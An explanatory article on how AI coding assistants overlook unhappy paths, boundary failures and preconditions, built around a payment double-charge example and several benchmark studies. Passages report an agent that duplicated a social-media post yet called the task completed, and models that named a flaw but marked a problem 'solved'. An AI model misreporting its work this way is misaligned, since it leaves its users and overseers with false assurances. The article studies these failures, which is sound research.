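# Limits of AI assistants at systems-level reasoning: edge cases, boundary failures and unhappy paths they do not raise unprompted

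## Systems-level reasoning, unhappy paths and unprompted warnings

In software engineering, systems-level reasoning means working out how components behave together, including when one fails or is slow. A component is anything that other parts of a system rely on, from a single function to a service on another machine. Language models, which are programs that produce text and code in reply to written requests, now do some of this reasoning because they write and review large parts of the software that companies run. Many work as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands over many steps inside a surrounding program called a harness.

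People who hand work to such an agent usually describe only what should happen when everything goes well. Someone who asks for a checkout page expects each customer to pay once per order and would find it odd to have to say so. This is an *implicit requirement*, something the finished system must do that the person requesting it did not state. Many implicit requirements concern failures. If an assistant neither handles a failure nor mentions it, the person who asked has no sign that there was anything to decide.

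### A customer pays twice

Consider an online shop that runs two services. The order service keeps track of what people buy, and the payment service charges their cards. A customer buys a lamp for £40.

1. The order service sends the payment service a request to charge £40 and starts a two-second timer.
2. The payment service charges the card.
3. The payment service replies, but the network is slow and the reply takes three seconds to arrive.
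4. By then the timer has run out. The order service follows the rule its programmer wrote for this case and sends the request again.
5. The payment service receives a request for £40 with nothing in it to mark it as a repeat, and charges the card a second time.

The customer has paid £80 for one lamp, and neither service has recorded an error worth waking anybody for.

An *interface* is the point where two components exchange data or control, together with the rules both must follow. In this example, the rules cover the format of the request and reply, but not what a repeated request means. The *happy path* is the sequence in which every input is valid and every component responds as expected. Here, that is one request, one charge and one prompt reply. An *unhappy path*, such as the five steps above, is any sequence in which an input is invalid or a component fails, responds late or responds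 incorrectly.

An *edge case* is a valid but unusual input or state, often at the limit of the permitted range. An order reduced to £0 by a voucher would be an edge case for the payment service, and a programmer could find it by studying that service alone. The double charge is a *boundary failure*, which arises where two components interact, even though each works when tested alone.

A *precondition* is something that must be true of an input for code to work correctly. The charging code has an unwritten precondition that every request represents a new purchase, and the order service breaks it by retrying. An *invariant* is a condition that must always hold. The shop's invariant is that no order leads to two charges. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), a study of the rules software agents follow to make payments, gives a general version of this invariant: one authorization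 or request may produce at most one economic or service effect.

The order service cannot simply find out what happened before it retries. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) gives the classic explanation. On a single computer, a failure either stops everything or leaves traces that the operating system can detect. Across a network, some components can fail while others carry on, and no common authority can determine which have failed. This is called *partial failure*. The caller cannot tell a broken cable from a crashed machine at the other end. *RetryBench* (2026) tests how models recover from failed calls and distinguishes three possibilities after a timeout: the call may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without any visible result. A retry is correct in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

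If the shop never retried, it would take some customers' money and still cancel their orders. According to *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, Amazon's guidance for users of its AWS cloud services, it is easy to do something at most once (send one request and stop) or at least once (keep sending until a confirmation comes back), but harder to do it exactly once.

Suppose the shop takes one million orders, and for 0.2% of them the payment succeeds but the reply arrives after the timer has run out. That makes 2,000 late replies. If the order service retries each of these payments once and every retry succeeds, 2,000 customers pay twice. The 0.2% is made up, but it is not unreasonably high. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable rate of false timeouts between two services, which would still mean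 1,000 double charges at this shop.

### How both services pass their tests

The payment service's tests check that one charge request produces one payment and that two produce two, which is correct because a customer may well want two lamps. The order service's tests use a stand-in for the payment service. In one test, the stand-in ignores the first request and answers the second, and the order service correctly retries and completes the order. No test covers the case where the stand-in charges the card but then doesn't reply.

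Connecting the real services and running a few trial orders would probably not help either. At a rate of 0.2%, a batch of 100 orders has about an 82% chance of containing no late replies (0.998^100).

Waldo and colleagues told almost the same story in 1994. They imagined a programmer who buys a rigorously tested queue, finds that the application crashes on timeouts, and makes it retry until it succeeds. The timeouts stop, but some jobs then run two, three or four times. The programmer blames the vendor, but the queue has no defect, and a better queue would not fix the problem because the entries contain nothing that identifies duplicates. The fix is to add a request identifier to the interface, which in the story is a fixed standard that the vendor cannot change.

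Payment companies added the identifier. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it many times has the same effect as doing it once, and payment systems usually make a charge idempotent with an idempotency key. Leach explained in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, that the client generates a unique value for each operation and sends the same value with every retry. If the first request never arrived, the key is new to the server, which makes the charge. If the charge went through and only the reply was lost, the server sends back the stored result without charging the card again. With such a key, the shop's 2,000 late replies lead to 2,000 extra messages and no double charges.

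The details are again rules about an interface, and *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft web standard, sets out several. A server should return a conflict error if a repeat arrives while the first request is still running, and reject a request that reuses a key with different contents. It may delete old keys if it publishes its policy for doing so.

That permission opens a new gap. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) describes how systems that use keys properly can still charge a customer twice. The key protects the customer only if the server keeps it for longer than the longest delay the client's settings allow between two attempts. If the payment service deletes keys after 24 hours and the order service, after a weekend outage, resends a request that is 60 hours old, the second charge goes through. Both settings are reasonable,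 but they are in different teams' configurations. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found a related gap in a checkout protocol with two forms, one of which requires the key while the other has a place for it but accepts requests without it.

An assistant that has learned to add an idempotency key whenever it sees a payment still has to compare the two ends.

### Knowing, finding and raising

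A model can show three separate abilities with the double charge. It may know that such failures exist, which a question like "What is an idempotency key for?" would show. It may find this one when given the two services and asked what could go wrong. Or it may address the problem unprompted. When told only to "add a retry to the order service", it would also add an idempotency key or warn that customers could now pay twice. Knowing that such failures exist is poor evidence that a model will address them unprompted. For someone who has never heard of the problem, this third ability matters most, because they won't think to ask.

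Two runs in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) show how uneven this can be within one model. The study gave current models office tasks and made some of their tool calls time out. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, had to publish a release announcement on social media. In one run it attached an idempotency key that nobody had asked for, and its retry did no harm. In another run it used no key. After its first attempt timed out, it checked the list of existing posts and posted again. The first post then appeared late, which left two announcements, and the model reported the task as completed. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, and recovering from a fault in the middle of a task is different from designing a system.

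To measure the difference, a researcher needs a set of problems that are known to be real. The *unprompted detection rate* is the share of them that a model raises or handles when nobody has asked it to look for problems. The *prompted detection rate* is the share of the same problems that it finds when asked to look:

unprompted rate = problems raised or handled unasked ÷ all real problems

prompted rate = problems found on request ÷ the same real problems

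Suppose 100 designs each contain one fault like the double charge. A model that raises 20 unasked and finds 80 on request has rates of 20% and 80%. It can evidently recognise most of these faults, so the 60-point difference points to behaviour, and a standing instruction to look for failures might change it. A model with rates of 10% and 15% is another matter. Telling it to look harder will do little, because it lacks either the ability or the information. Those two have different remedies. If the model has seen only the order service's code, it cannot establish whether the payment service recognises repeats, and the researcher can test for this by supplying the missing file. (The model could also have asked for it.)

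The closest published match to these two rates comes from mathematics. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models of the time on 1,200 problems with planted errors, such as two contradictory statements, with and without an instruction to check the premises. Every model did better with the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reported 28.2% of the errors unprompted and 73.2% when told to check. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was built for step-by-step reasoning, reported 4.0% and 74.2%. Li and colleagues concluded that many models were able to check premises but did not do so unless told to.

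That reading is fair, but the study never gave a model both the instruction to check and a *sound* problem, so it could not measure false alarms. A model told to find faults may start to find them everywhere, and a developer who gets twenty warnings about every change will soon stop reading them. The wording of the request also matters. "Could a retry charge the customer twice?" names the fault the model is supposed to find, so a prompted detection rate means little without the prompt that produced it.

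Newer models do much better on a similar task. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each with an impossible condition, such as a load that would already have collapsed the beam. They did not warn the models, and they also posed a valid version of each problem. In runs from late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. The 2025 figures therefore do not describe the strongest models of autumn 2026, at least on short, self-contained problems, where a fault is easier to see than one spread over two services.

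Yang and Wang also found that a model can describe a problem in its reply but not report it in the required status. Three recent models (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still gave the status as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the flaw, even though it was clear to anyone who read the whole reply.

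Changing the answer format had a large effect. When the status options were "solved" and "flawed", with a space to name the defect, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, with no instruction to check. It also solved fewer of the valid twins, 19 instead of 24. This supports the idea that instructions and formats can close a gap between the two rates, but it also shows that doing so may worsen performance elsewhere. The rates can also vary widely between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 in three runs, then 12 in a fourth with the same prompt.

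### Tests that the model can see, and other evidence

Many experiments on coding agents score only the finished program, not what the agent wrote about it. They use *visible tests*, which the model can run while it works, and *held-out tests*, which the researchers keep back to judge the result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that the gap between the two reveals features that work separately but fail together. For a database, the visible tests try each type of query command separately, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, and the held-out tests combine several commands in a single query. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The gap is Δ = *s*<sub>val</sub> − *s*<sub>test</sub>, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. An agent that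 passes all the visible tests and 70% of the held-out tests has a Δ of 0.30. In the shop, the visible tests would cover a charge and a retry, and a held-out test would lose the reply after the charge and count the payments. Such a test records only whether the agent *handled* the problem. An agent that left the fault in place but clearly warned about it would fail, although its user would be better off than one who got the same code without a warning.

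The evidence comes from theory, experiments, records from deployed software and studies of people. Theory suggests reasons why a model might not mention a failure it can recognise, such as the way possible interactions multiply as a system grows, but it cannot establish how often this happens. Experiments can measure how often, because the researchers planted the faults and know how many there were, although the tasks are small and the results are specific to particular models on particular dates. Records from deployed software cover real systems with real losses, but they cannot provide a detection rate because they rarely include what the developer asked the model and they leave out failures that an assistant prevented. Studies of people examine the developer who reads the agent's work and who may, through automation bias, take its silence about a failure as a sign that somebody has checked.

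## Why a model might not mention a failure it can recognise

There are at least six possible reasons a model might add a retry without mentioning the risk of double charges, even if it can recognise that risk. Several could apply to the same reply. Which ones apply affects what the remedy is and whether it would help to tell the model to look for failures.

Most explanations for why a model doesn't mention a failure it can recognise are arguments with few measurements behind them. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed research on where models' reasoning goes wrong. They note that models are still largely black boxes, which researchers study through their answers to carefully designed questions. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, sorted more than 300 papers and found progress hard to compare, because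 a gain may come from the prompt or the structure of one benchmark rather than from better reasoning.

### More combinations than anyone can test

A system with *n* features needs *n* tests to try each feature once, but it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Going from 20 features to 40 doubles the number of single-feature tests, but raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780 and the number of triples from 1,140 to 9,880. Nobody tests all these combinations, so a developer or a model has to pick out the few that matter.

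If this is the main cause, models should do well on features one at a time and worse as the number of features grows. SpecBench measures this gap. Song and colleagues describe a similar pattern outside software, where models that can handle each of two facts often fail to combine them, and do worse with more steps or irrelevant material.

But people have to consider the same number of pairs, and a model that reads the code can use it to choose which ones to check. In most of the 190 pairs, the two services probably have nothing to do with each other. The number of pairs also can't explain why a model doesn't mention the failure in the shop example, which has two services and therefore only one pair.

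### Training rewards the checks that exist

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a program and earns a reward if it passes a set of tests. If no test simulates losing the reply after a charge, a program with an idempotency key earns the same reward as one without, so the reward doesn't teach the model which is better. Benchmarks can also omit such cases. Many filter out invalid inputs because a specification that doesn't mention them gives no correct output to compare against.

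If this account is right, a model should handle an empty list, which test suites often include, more reliably than a slow reply between two services, which they seldom include. Outsiders mostly can't see the tests that companies use in training, so they can't check whether the pattern matches. Claude Opus 5.5 also once added an idempotency key that nobody had asked for, so tests may not explain all the precautions a model takes.

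Having models write more tests might not solve this, because the tests can be wrong too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models fairly good at judging whether a program was correct still wrote test suites that accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. The suites included requirements that were not in the specification. In the shop, such a suite might require an error message for every repeated request. It would then fail a correct payment service that returns the stored result, and training on it would teach the model to avoid that fix.

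The models in that experiment answered without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning switched on, one of Anthropic's Opus models came much closer to writing tests as well as it judged programs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did not improve.

### Example code shows the happy path

A tutorial on taking payments shows the call that takes a payment but rarely covers a reply that arrives late, because that would distract from the lesson. Models are first trained to predict the next word in huge collections of such text. Some researchers whose work Song and colleagues review attribute reasoning failures to this objective, because it favours familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning.

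Suppose that 90 of every 100 payment calls in the training text have no idempotency key. A model that simply reproduced those proportions would leave the key out nine times in ten, even though it had read about keys and could explain them perfectly well. (The 90 is invented. The real share is unknown.)

The surrounding code should then strongly affect whether the model guards against a failure. In a codebase where every other payment call includes a key, the model should add one without being told. Some researchers have looked for signs of this in single functions by measuring the probability a model gives to the start of a check that it then leaves out.

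Training text also includes incident write-ups and reliability guides, though, and later training changes what a model does with it. This explanation also accounts for missing code better than for a missing warning, because a model could write the usual tutorial code and still add a sentence about retries.

### The facts are somewhere else

A model given only the order service's code has not been told that the payment service deletes its keys after 24 hours, or that last year's outage lasted a weekend. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* quotes two executives on this problem, neither of whom offered a measurement. Spiros Xanthos of Resolve AI said that most of the context a model needs is in live systems, and that experienced developers know it from years of running them. John Callery-Coyne of ReflexAI warned that giving a model a whole codebase can just add noise,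 because there is a practical limit to how much it can reason about at once.

If they are right, showing the model the two services' settings should help far more than telling it to be careful, as long as the model doesn't overlook the relevant facts among the others.

A model that lacks some of the facts can still give a useful warning. Without seeing the payment service, for example, it can write, "If the payment service doesn't recognise repeats, this retry can charge the customer twice." Missing facts also don't explain every omission, because models miss faults that are fully visible to them, such as the contradictory statements that Li and colleagues planted in mathematics problems.

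### An absence is harder to notice

The order service's request has no idempotency key. To object, a reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of this problem by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements deleted, then asking which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The 4,302 tasks averaged 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, which is short for these models, and a simple program could have solved them all.

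The score was F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the listed lines that really are missing, with recall *R*, the share of the missing lines that the model lists:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A model that copied out a whole poem would have perfect recall but a precision of only about 10% and an F1 of about 18%. The table gives scores for some of the models. The last column shows their scores when Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something.

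| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

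The same models found *added* text easily. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models in the bottom rows scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single gap in a design may be especially hard for them to notice.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. The improvement with markers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many gaps there were and where, which would help anyone doing the task.

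A later run of AbsenceBench makes a fixed limit look less likely. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a file format for describing evaluations, reports scores from a version of the benchmark rebuilt by a coding agent and compares them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores in the original. The model in the new run scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On pull requests, the better of two versions found 99.9% of the missing lines but scored only 44.7%, because it listed about 13 lines per task when fewer than four were missing. The scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2025 because the new run gave the model the documents in smaller chunks. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026, so there is no official score for the strongest current models.

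AbsenceBench is also easier than a design review because the model has the complete original beside the damaged copy, whereas nobody reviewing the order service has a correct version to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, where they asked models to check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below a clean version of the same note, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Eight versions of the checker did so 79–94% of the time when the flawed note contained added or altered facts, and 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing.

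Attention may not be needed to explain this. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can read a wrong entry in a list and challenge it, but has to think of a missing entry unaided. When they planted errors in answer keys, models' detection rate for wrong extra entries was 30 percentage points above their false-alarm rate. For omissions, the gap was 9 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

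If that is the reason, people should also find omissions harder to notice than other errors, but the evidence conflicts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions from a chain of reasoning were the hardest errors for both people and models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

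Asking again may not help much. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models spotted omissions in 28.4% of calls and contradictions in 100%. Five independent tries per item, each with a 28.4% chance of success, would catch about 81% of the omissions at least once (1 − 0.716^5). The models caught only 42.0% because they kept missing the same ones.

### A warning may cost the assistant its reward

Assistants also go through preference training, in which people, or models used in their place, compare two replies to the same request, and the assistant is trained towards the kind they prefer. Suppose a user asks for a retry on failed payment requests. One reply adds the retry, and the other adds it with a paragraph explaining that it could charge a customer twice. A rater may well prefer the first, which is shorter and does what the user asked. The double charge happens weeks later, too late to affect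 the rating.

Even a mild preference could have a large effect. In the standard mathematical model of this training, if raters pick the plain reply with probability *p*, training multiplies the odds of a plain reply against a warning by

(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. With *p* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, odds that started even become about 58 to 1. These numbers are only an illustration, and raters who liked warnings would push the odds just as far the other way.

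It is therefore crucial whether raters favour or penalise warnings about failures, and there is little evidence on this. Song and colleagues report that preference training can amplify raters' own biases, but this does not show that raters dislike such warnings. Assistants also have a reputation for adding unwanted caveats, which would be surprising if raters generally penalised warnings.

There is better evidence that models can notice a problem and continue anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), models given questions that lacked a necessary fact sometimes recognised that it was missing and still gave a definite answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made two open models better at detecting the missing fact and at declining to answer, but they still detected it more often than they declined. Yang and Wang similarly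 saw models explain a flaw and then mark the problem as "solved".

*RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise, without telling them to check. On average, the models detected 51.5% of the false premises, and once they had detected one, they usually located it and chose a sensible response. This suggests that models stay silent more because they miss the problem than because they hold back. If researchers judge only the reply, though, they can't tell whether a model missed the false premise or noticed it and said nothing.

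Differences between models give some support to explanations based on training. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4o criticised 11.0% of the flawed premises when not told to check for them, and DeepSeek-V3 criticised 40.5%. Both models use attention and neither is a reasoning model, so a limit shared by all such models can't explain the difference.

### Would it help to tell the model to look for failures?

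The explanations give different answers.

| Explanation | Expected effect of "look for failures" | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Too many combinations | Some, but less as the system grows | Naming the components that share data or money |
| Training rewards existing checks | Large, if the model learned about the failure elsewhere | Adding failures to the training tests |
| Example code shows the happy path | Large, because the model now draws on text about failures | Surrounding code that already handles them |
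| The facts are elsewhere | Small, apart from questions and conditional warnings | Supplying settings and incident records |
| Absences are hard to notice | Small | A list of specific things to check |
| Warnings cost reward | Large, because the user has now asked for them | Rewarding useful warnings |

Li and colleagues' results fit the rows that predict a large effect. But a contradiction between two statements appears in the text, while the double charge comes from something missing. The best test of an instruction on omissions is by Fox and colleagues, whose company sells evaluation tools.

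Adding an instruction to report omissions to a checking prompt that had not mentioned them raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% of the notes with a missing fact, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The model still missed the omissions in about three quarters of those notes. On a separate set of medical texts that contained wrong statements but no omissions, telling the model to check for completeness as well raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%, so the model was mostly flagging more texts whether or not they contained errors.

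Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Running these as separate steps caught 24.6% of the omissions, with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but only when the model had room to reason at length.

For the shop, the equivalent would be to list every request that one service sends another and, for each one, check what happens if the work is done but the reply gets lost. That would probably catch the double charge. But the list is harder to produce than for a clinical note, where the facts that belong in the note are already in the transcript. No document contains all the ways a system can fail, so somebody has to write that list, and models tend to leave things out of lists.

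Reasoning may help models with the simpler cases. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for all the words that fit. Without reasoning, models were much worse at this than at judging the words one by one. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost completely closed the gap. "Check every remote call for a lost reply" is a similar rule. The 24-hour limit on stored keys is harder, because someone has to know that such limits exist before they can write a rule about them.

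## Experiments on single functions: missing checks and ignored preconditions

A function is the smallest piece of code in which a model can leave something out, and researchers can look for omissions by calling it with awkward inputs. These tests can show whether a model adds checks without being asked, though they can't reveal boundary failures between two services.

Benchmarks that filter out invalid inputs can't show whether code checks for them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) filtered them out by writing functions' preconditions as assertions, lines such as `assert n > 0` that stop the program if the condition is false. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted the faults of early code models into classes, including two that developers still complain about. One is the missing corner case, where code fails on an unusual input. The other is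 the "non-prompted consideration", where the model adds something the request didn't mention.

### Fewer checks than people write

Researchers tested four then state-of-the-art code models on tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real software projects. The models' code was less robust than human-written code for the same functions in 35.2% of cases, and missing conditional checks caused over 90% of the deficiencies. For example, a function that subtracts a voucher from an order's total may crash if it doesn't first check that the customer has a voucher. About 70% of the missing checks belonged in the function's first line, where programmers often handle bad input.

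The 35.2% includes only the cases where the model did worse than the person, so it doesn't measure how often the model did better. A missing check does no harm if the calling code has already performed that check.

The researchers then looked for signs of the missing checks in the models' token scores. A model writes code one token at a time and scores every possible next token. In 63% of the cases where the code needed a conditional check and didn't have one, `if` was among the three highest-scoring tokens. For example, if a model gives `order` a probability of 70%, `return` 15% and `if` 8% at the start of the voucher function, it will usually write `order`, even though `if` ranks third.

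The 63% is good evidence that the model knew about the check and left it out only if `if` ranks in the top three much less often at other line beginnings. `if` is one of the most common ways to begin a line of code, so it may rank that high at many places where no check is needed. If it does so at 60% of all line beginnings, the 63% is almost no evidence, but if it does so at 20%, the 63% is strong evidence. The token also doesn't show what the model would have checked, since either `voucher is None` or `order.total > 100` could have followed it.

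A better test would make the model write `if` and examine what it writes next. The same researchers built a repair tool that does something similar without retraining the model. At each line, a checker determines whether to intervene, and if so, the tool raises the scores of tokens that begin a check. If raising the scores were enough wherever `if` was already among the top three tokens, the tool could have repaired more than half of the deficient code (roughly 63% of 90%). It reduced the proportion of less robust code by 10%, which means from 35.2% to about 32% if the reduction is relative, or to about 25% if it is in percentage points. Either the tool often intervened in the wrong places, or the models often couldn't supply the right condition after starting a check.

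The tool added 33.4% overhead. It also had the highest average share of tasks solved at the first attempt, 43.57%, so the extra checks don't seem to have interfered with the functions' main work.

Sometimes a model identifies the right check but implements it incorrectly. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a function that sends a web request and must raise a specific error if the request fails. The model put the check in the right place and raised the right error, but the code didn't compile because it read the error details from fields and methods that didn't exist in the project. The model hadn't been given the definitions it needed. A test that only ran the code would record a failure to handle the error, even though the model had identified the condition correctly.

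### Inputs that break the rules

*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used Python tasks that already had preconditions written as assertions, and tested whether models' functions rejected inputs that violated them. Other benchmarks discard such inputs.

One of the tasks is to calculate the lateral surface of a cone from its radius *r* and height *h*:

area = π*r*√(*r*² + *h*²)

For *r* = −3 and *h* = 4, the formula gives an area of about −47.1, which is impossible for a cone. Python raises no error, and the calling code continues with that result.

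To build such inputs, Lim and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini translate each assertion into formal logic. An input to a function with *n* assertions could violate any of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 combinations of them. For each combination, a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions) looked for an input that violated only those assertions. The researchers then ran every input through a correct solution with its assertions removed, and kept only those it processed without crashing.

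The cone function has four assertions: the radius and height must each be a number, and each must be positive. These can be violated in 15 combinations, but most are excluded because they involve a non-numeric input such as "abc", which can't be a positive number and would crash the formula anyway. Such a crash doesn't show that the function checks its inputs. The remaining cases are a radius that is zero or negative, a height that is zero or negative, or both.

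The final benchmark has 364 tasks. Lim and colleagues tested five open models of modest size with three prompts. The standard prompt gave only the original task, the second also stated the preconditions in words, and the third added a few examples of invalid inputs. In each table entry, the first figure is the share of tasks the model solved on valid inputs at the first attempt, and the second is the share of invalid inputs its code rejected.

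| Model | Standard prompt | Preconditions stated | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 80.8% / 0% | 73.3% / 27.2% | 70.9% / 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.8% / 0% | 74.8% / 22.7% | 69.6% / 48.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.4% / 0% | 71.3% / 40.7% | 73.0% / 50.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76.0% / 0% | 70.8% / 38.2% | 73.2% / 50.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.8% / 0% | 70.6% / 24.3% | 69.7% / 51.8% |

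The five models' scores of zero may reflect how Lim and colleagues define rejection. They count only an `AssertionError`, the error that a failed assertion produces. But Python programmers usually raise a `ValueError` when a caller passes a bad value, and the standard prompt doesn't ask for assertions. A function that refused a negative radius with a clear `ValueError` would fail the test. The zeros are good evidence that these models don't write assertions unless asked, but weaker evidence that they never reject bad input.

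It is also debatable whether the functions should have rejected these inputs, since many developers would be happy for a small internal function to leave such checks to its caller. Lim and colleagues used o4-mini to judge whether each task's assertions matched requirements that the description stated or implied, and it accepted 88% of the tasks. Whether an unstated precondition counted as a requirement therefore depended on a model's judgment.

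Low scores are harder to excuse when the prompt states the preconditions, because the model doesn't have to infer them. Even then, the model's code accepted most of the invalid inputs. In one task, the prompt said that the first input must be a non-empty string and the second a string of length one. The DeepSeek model's code checked both lengths but not whether the inputs were strings, apparently because the model treated "string" as a description of the inputs rather than a requirement to check.

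Examples raised the scores further, to 49–53%, but these scores may overstate the models' ability. Each example showed the model which inputs to reject and how to reject them, with an `AssertionError`. The examples also came from the same pool as the test inputs, so a model may have seen some of the inputs it was scored on.

Neither prompt change measures how often models find preconditions when asked, because both state the preconditions. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) comes closer, as it had models turn descriptions of functions into formal specifications. When the models were asked only what must be true of the result, 75.8–82.0% of the specifications were unsound because they allowed inputs that violated the reference precondition. When asked for preconditions too, the OpenAI models did no worse, although the task was harder, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts agreed with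 all the tests reached 97%. Those models could evidently work out many preconditions when asked.

In ContractEval, models added more checks when given the examples but solved fewer tasks, averaging 71.3% across the five models, compared with 77.7% with the standard prompt. One task was to add up a list of numbers after squaring those at positions divisible by three and cubing those at other positions divisible by four. Given the examples, a model checked its inputs properly but left numbers unchanged at positions divisible by both three and four. Positions are counted from zero, which is divisible by both, so the function returned 2 for the list [2] instead of 4.

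All five models are far smaller than the strongest models of autumn 2026, and the scores date from October 2025. Larger models may well follow stated preconditions more reliably. Finding out how they handle unstated ones would require a new run, preferably one that accepts a `ValueError`.

### 86,726 programs that failed

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied failures on a much larger scale. They collected 86,726 programs that either didn't compile (52,669) or crashed during testing (34,057). Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 programming-contest problems. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the open model GPT-oss-120b and four smaller open ones. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into classes, and its labels exactly matched those of human experts 81–91% of the time on a sample.

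Most of the compilation errors were missing imports and mismatched types, which a coding agent that compiles its own work finds within seconds. The crashes are more relevant to edge cases. The table shows the main classes of crash as shares of all crashes in each language.

| Class of crash | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index outside the data | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Number too large for its type | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
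| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Wrong assumption about input format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Endless or too deep recursion | 8.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

A typical indexing error occurs in a loop that reads the item two places back in a list. The loop works from the third item onwards, but near the beginning it tries to read item −1, which doesn't exist. Inputs to contest problems are guaranteed to be within a stated range and format, so most of these crashes are failures on valid inputs, and some of the programs were probably just wrong. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that generated code often lacks basic input checks, which is plausible, but contest programs have little reason to check their input.

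Shares also don't measure how often a model fails. Qwen2.5 14B had 924 Java crashes and GPT-oss-120b had 132, yet indexing errors made up similar shares of them, at 49.8% and 41.7%. The newer and larger model made far fewer mistakes, of much the same kinds. The study didn't include any of the strongest models of 2026, so it can't show whether that improvement has continued.

The Rust column shows how much the crash count depends on whether a language reports an error. In debug mode, Rust stops a program when a number grows too large for its type. In the other three languages, the program usually carries on with a wrong number. Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,508 such crashes in Rust and 62 in C++ for the same set of problems. They left out wrong answers, so a C++ program that overflowed, printed a wrong answer and exited normally isn't among the 86,726. Differences between the languages'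 number types may also explain part of the gap.

They also gave the models feedback after each failure and allowed up to two more attempts. They counted an error as "fixed" only if the new program passed every test, so the repair rates understate how often the original error was removed. For missing imports, the error disappeared in 80.4% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed every test, presumably because the rest had other faults. Crashes were much harder to remove, and roughly 60% to 75% of the programs, depending on the class, still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback. Models fully fixed 4.5% of the indexing errors and less than 10% of the crashes in any class.

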